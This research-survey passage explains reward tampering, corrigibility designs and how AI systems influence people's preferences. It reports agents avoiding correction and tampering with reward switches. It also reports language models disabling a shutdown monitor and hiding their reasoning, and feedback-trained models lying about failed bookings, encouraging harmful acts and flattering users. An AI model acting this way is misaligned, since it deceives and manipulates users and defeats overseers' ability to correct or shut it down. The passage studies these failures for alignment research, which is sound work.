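Someone has to choose the default, which does not have to be a good way to act. For example, checking every guest's identification would earn the concert robot −1 per guest, but it would reveal exactly what the robot needs to know. Choosing a default is harder when people disagree about whose answer should count, as the two parents do.

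The agent also needs a model good enough to work out what would have happened. Everitt and colleagues explain that it can learn to estimate this if the same stable causal rules govern people's responses in the real and imagined worlds. Farquhar and colleagues add that for effects spread over more than one time step, experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, such as those that hold inside a simulator. Inferring what people would have written without the agent's influence is much harder after it has influenced the world for ten years than in the case of an envelope an hour from now.

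The most serious drawback of preventing this influence is that people lose the power to correct the agent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an unriggable one must decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase, and its owner adds a rule about vases. If the robot's default policy is to stand still, then under that policy the vase would not have broken and the owner would not have added the rule, so the robot can conclude that the rule is not part of its goal.

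Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise say that a default policy is unsuitable where people want actual control. Under their alternative for the concert robot, drinks count only for the 1% of guests whom a human checks. The robot rarely knows which guests these are, so it has to treat every guest as if the human's verdict might count.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Another approach is to let people change the reward function while trying to stop the agent from exploiting this. To see the incentive to tamper, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, honest work earns at most r, and some action always makes the observed reward 1. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves that a step of honest work then earns the agent at least 1 − r less than tampering.

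Everitt and colleagues study tampering in a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also step on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and for diamonds. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

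One remedy is to have the agent evaluate all future states with its present reward function, so that it gains nothing from having a more generous one later. But an agent that foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks avoids the user and keeps its mistaken goal. An agent that plans as if it will always pursue its present goal has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so it is corrected and ends up collecting diamonds. Its false belief about its own future makes it easy to correct but unable to prepare for a correction. For example, it may fill the goal area with rocks and later have to clear them out. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents of this kind.

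Agents built on the two uninfluenceable designs do prepare. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and visits the user as soon as possible to learn about it. A counterfactual agent whose default is to visit the user can work out what it would have learned there and go straight for the diamonds. Both designs give the agent a motive to gather information, which could cause harm if, for example, it interrogated the user by force.

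All these results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Without this assumption, an agent might change its goal to persuade others that it will cooperate. The results also do not cover a different kind of tampering, in which the agent gives the reward function misleading observations, for example by sticking pictures of diamonds on its camera. To address this, Everitt and colleagues consider rewards based on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows.

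*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by present values into a working method. When an experience brings a reward the agent did not expect, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies with its present estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it gives the lower score. If those estimates are always within ε of the true value, the agent never accepts an experience that would make the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε.

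Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. One gridworld was a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. Across ten random seeds, their agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the faulty reward. Much of the protection came from the clean data on which the agents first trained. Freezing the reward model learned from those data worked as well in five of the seven tasks. In the gridworld where the researchers varied the amount of early training, an agent with no early training behaved like an ordinary learner.

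The method also preserves whatever the agent values at the start. If its estimates already reward an exploit, the agent will accept experiences that lead to more of it. If it began by valuing rocks, it could reject a user's correction for the same reason it rejects tampering. Opryshko and colleagues recognise that a poor starting point can entrench bad preferences.

### Making a change of goal cost nothing

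Armstrong and O'Rourke propose compensating the agent when people replace its reward function R with R′. At the moment of the change, it receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

where V*(R) is the most it could still have expected under the old function and V(R′) is what it now expects under the new one. An agent that could have earned 10 more from rocks, and now expects 4 from diamonds, receives 6. Its total is 10 either way, so it has no reason to prevent the change or bring it about. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ afterwards. The weakness is that the agent is equally indifferent to the compensation rule itself and would lose nothing by deleting it.

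*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a different construction. The designers first give the agent a way to refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to block updates in other ways. They then reward each action according to what it would have been worth if the agent had refused the update, even if the agent accepts it, and add a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, and it does not plan for later rewards.

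Suppose an agent is heading for a target worth 10. The direct route crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. A detour to a button that disables the tile costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are

| Choice | Original value | New value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
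| Detour to the button, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Forbidding refusal alone would have led it to go to the button, and a large reward for shutting down would have given it a reason to trigger shutdown requests.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) with coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When Hudson instructed them to pass the tests and mentioned a way to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The change made the models accept shutdown, but they behaved no better beforehand and still cheated in 92%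 of cases. Hudson changed only the instructions, so the test does not show what training on such a goal would do.

The construction gives an agent no reason to avoid blocking updates if it loses nothing by it, and the agent may also block them by accident. It also requires the agent to predict accurately what each action would be worth if it refused the update.

### Rewarding only the next step

Both the child and the concert robot do something now to collect an easier reward later. An agent that considers only its immediate reward has no such motive, but it also doesn't plan ahead. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) add foresight by having an overseer judge how useful each action is likely to be. The agent's reward for an action is its immediate reward plus this approval. They prove that such an agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not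 any later ones. A child trained this way would get no immediate reward from the ease of a banker's career, so its choice of parent would depend on which one the overseer thought it should ask.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, which made passing easy. With the new method, its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

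This method keeps the agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until after the game. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks from those systems limited. The method also does not stop the agent from misleading the overseer about the present step. The overseer must also give approval without seeing how the action turned out, because when Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, the agent could again learn to exploit its reward over several steps.

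## What if the agent's actions really change people's preferences?

Suppose an assistant is designing a house for someone who wants a tall one, but a low house is easier to build. The assistant could ask leading questions, so that the answers suggest the owner wants a low house. Its estimate of the owner's preference would then be wrong, because the owner would still want a tall house. Or it could talk the owner into wanting a low house. Its estimate would then be right, and further evidence would only confirm it.

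The leading questions are a case of riggable learning, which we can prevent by having the agent learn about a fact it cannot affect. This does not settle the second case, where the assistant's actions affect what the owner will want when the house is finished, and what the owner wanted at the start may no longer be the right thing to build.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, so the assistant is right about how she feels, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

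The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because methods that infer a reward function from people's behaviour also pick up hunger, moods and false beliefs. For example, someone who turns down a second breakfast because they are full has not changed their values. Similarly, if the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer agreement, the learned reward will be higher for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this bias from the ratings to the chatbot's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could remove all these influences to find a person's "true" reward function, since that would require either a correct model of every human bias or a person who was fully informed and perfectly calm. They therefore use "cognitive state" to mean everything in a person that affects how they rate events.

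### A reward function that can change

Their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to the usual state of the world, s. An action can change both, with probability

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). A reward function can rate any event, including one that happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. People can say today, for instance, what they think of being happily manipulated tomorrow.

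A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. The designer then has to decide whose ratings count. Making θ part of the state and using a single reward function that depends on it does not avoid this decision, because someone must still choose whether the person's earlier, present or later self rates each event.

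In the main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| | Rating by natural Bob | Rating by conspiracy-theorist Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the other Bob always wants to see them. The problem is therefore normatively ambiguous.

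Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Starting from natural Bob, the totals over H steps are

- always do nothing: 10H
- always show the theories: −100 + 100(H − 1)

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing the theories scores 0. Over three steps, showing the theories scores 100 compared with 30 for doing nothing, and the gap grows with each further step. The system therefore converts Bob whenever its horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise total clicks have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

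Natural Bob's −100 could grow with the number of steps he would spend as a conspiracy theorist, to reflect how much he objects to becoming one, but the other Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and this would go on forever. Scoring by current preferences also requires adding up ratings from different versions of Bob as if they were on the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

A second example has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once energised she would want the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone cannot get both answers from any formula that uses only the model's states, probabilities and ratings.

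### Scoring by the preferences people started with

An alternative is to learn Bob's preferences at the start and score everything by those. If he starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns his preferences, it keeps showing him the theories, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because the system may have kept him a conspiracy theorist in the meantime. Similarly, a therapy chatbot could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed at the first session but would otherwise have come to question.

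Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he does not pursue it. An assistant that scores by his ambition motivates him to write, and he becomes a poet, hates it, and rates every step at −10. The assistant continues because Derek would have approved under his initial preferences.

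### Longer and shorter horizons

The recommender converts Bob only when it looks at least three steps ahead, so a designer might shorten its horizon. To study this fix, Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's cognitive states evolve relative to that baseline. Unlike the control incentives in causal influence diagrams, this definition includes changes that are only side effects.

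A longer horizon makes new kinds of influence possible, such as those that take many steps to carry out. It also leaves more time for the reward gained through influence to exceed the reward lost in exerting it. Carroll and colleagues consider a class of problems with two reward functions, no chance events and a preference change that can't be reversed. They prove that if the long-run average reward, scored by current preferences, can be higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy will bring about the change once the horizon is long enough.

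But a longer horizon can also reveal harmful effects. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait because people click on it, while one that looks further ahead learns that users become disillusioned and click less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, although they could also let a system learn how to make users addicted.

These effects can combine. Suppose influencing someone gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing always gives 1. Influence is then optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 16 steps would miss the problem.

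### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score a policy. The third column shows what is optimal under each when Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Convert | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert | Ignores all earlier objections |
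| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave alone | Cannot improve on that development, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |
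| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leave alone | Shows clickbait and cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose, and it can still lead people away from the chosen state |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. It favours converting Bob even with a horizon of one step, because Bob approves once he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then do well by persuading its judges through flattery or by hiding information.

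ParetoUD, one of the two objectives that Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. Among those policies, it picks one that no other can outscore under one reward function without scoring worse under another. It leaves Bob and Derek alone, but it also never nudges Diana.

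Even this test can allow questionable influence. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should do this, yet Charlie's rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5 because he is now anxious and still short of his target. The test doesn't detect this drop because each reward function compares amounts of water with Charlie's anxiety held fixed, so none compares being anxious with being calm. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess and acknowledge that their model cannot directly express preferences about moving from one reward function to another.

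### Limits on how a system may change people

An AI system may still be able to help people whose preferences change, even though all eight objectives fail. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self counts. Societies also combine the preferences of many citizens, although theorems show that no method of doing so has every desirable property. A system might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without maximising a single correct objective, but it is difficult to say what makes a trade-off acceptable.

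Influence is sometimes clearly useful. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that an agent should help shoppers form opinions about product features they have no opinion about yet. In its simulated test, an agent talks with a user for up to five turns and succeeds if the user then picks the item that suits them best. The test fixes that item in advance and assumes that opinions never change once formed, so a user's earlier and later preferences cannot conflict.

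For harder cases, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to limit influence by "meta-preferences", which concern how a system may change a person. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five requirements:

- Inner coherence: it should not put a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values into lasting conflict.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should not regret the course of events when looking back.
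- Bounded influence: it should not change preferences too much or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

For bounded influence, they compare the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Σ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B

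Here d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the sum runs over the steps, and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to each step.

The requirements lead to different conclusions about Bob and Diana. Reflective endorsement alone would allow the recommender to convert Bob, since he approves afterwards, so it has the same flaw as final reward. A tight limit on influence would protect Bob but also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, because the two problems have the same structure. Epistemic integrity can distinguish the two cases if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer tells Diana nothing untrue, because it uses information about beliefs that the original model leaves out.

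The formula for bounded influence compares average preferences, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If a system tossed a coin to decide whether to push someone far to the political left or equally far to the right, the average could stay the same, and the formula would then measure no influence.

The limit also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone with an addiction. Preferences also change without any AI. In survey data collected for *HorizonBench* (2026), about 17.5% of life events changed people's preferences, with a change defined as two to five of six ratings moving by at least three points. Under a baseline of fixed preferences, such changes would be wrongly attributed to the system. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of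 baseline, the distance measure and the size of every limit, and they have not tested the proposal.

### Learners that shift their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether learning systems exploit their influence when their designers do not intend them to. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a change can be good, as when an effective collision alarm reduces the number of collisions. It can also be a form of cheating, as when a news recommender meant to predict clicks drives away the readers who are hard to predict.

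In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. The agent is meant to care only about its present reward, so it should defect. Agents trained by an ordinary method almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, because learners that had cooperated earlier scored better by the time of the comparison and were copied.

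Selection over longer periods was only part of the explanation, because cooperation also appeared when the procedure compared learners after every step. A simple Q-learning agent, trained alone and only for immediate reward, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its present action could not change the state it was already in. But while its policy stayed the same, it usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation looked better in its records than it was, and the agent learned from this evidential influence as if it were causal.

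Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users came back more often if they liked the top article, and showing them a topic always increased their interest in it. Some shift in interests was therefore certain, and the experiment measured how much the training method added. Over 20 runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Training rewarded only accurate predictions, so the extra shift was an unintended means to accuracy.

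Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited a different learner. This removed most of the unwanted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the news simulation.

Language models can also shift their own data when developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that the size of the shift depends on the original human text. Harmful shifts were larger when that text had a more varied vocabulary, and smaller when it had more varied meaning and higher quality. A political lean in the text could grow, shrink or reverse. These shifts were side effects, since nothing in the training rewarded them.

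### Language models trained to please an audience

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings:

- In therapy conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
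- When a booking failed, it said that the booking had succeeded or discouraged the user from travelling.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
- On political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

Training rewarded positive feedback, and rewarded manipulation only when it produced that feedback. The settings also differ in what the model influenced. The lie about the booking distorted the user's feedback but didn't change their wish to travel. The therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing. The advice to undecided users comes closest to changing preferences, because it changed what they chose to do.

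In another test, only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Its results on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

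Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, some of them unrealistic, and in their main experiments they looked only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that a longer horizon can make manipulation worse, but when Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, the training was too unstable to show whether it does.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win customers, voters and readers from a simulated audience of 20 characters. Each character compared two messages, gave its thoughts and picked one. The models learned from the winning messages and from the characters' comments. Another model then checked how many messages contained false claims:

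| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training directly rewarded the models for winning the audience's choice. The false claims were a by-product, and they increased in five of the six cases even though the models were told to be truthful. In the sixth, the model won more often while making fewer false claims, so persuasion did not always require deception. The gains in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. But choosing between two descriptions does not show a lasting change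 in what someone wants.

### Changes in real people

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of longer-lasting change. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. They rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had asked for a human.

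A 28-day study with OpenAI followed 981 people who had short daily conversations with an AI on personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. When the conversations turned personal, people became more inclined to discuss personal matters with an AI and less inclined to do so with a human. Non-personal conversations had no such effect.

The researchers did not train the AI on the participants' responses or reward it for changing their preferences, so the shift was a side effect of use. Some of the shift may also be a change in belief. Shi and colleagues suggest that people may discover an AI is more empathic than they expected, and people who learn this can reasonably choose differently even if they want the same things as before.

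Either way, a company that surveyed these users after a month would find more demand for AI support than before, and its own product would have created part of that demand. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves people's preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes. The experiments have not yet tested this directly. Shi and colleagues measured real people's preferences over time but did not train a model on them. Williams and colleagues, as well as El and Zou, trained models on simulated people but did not measure lasting preferences.
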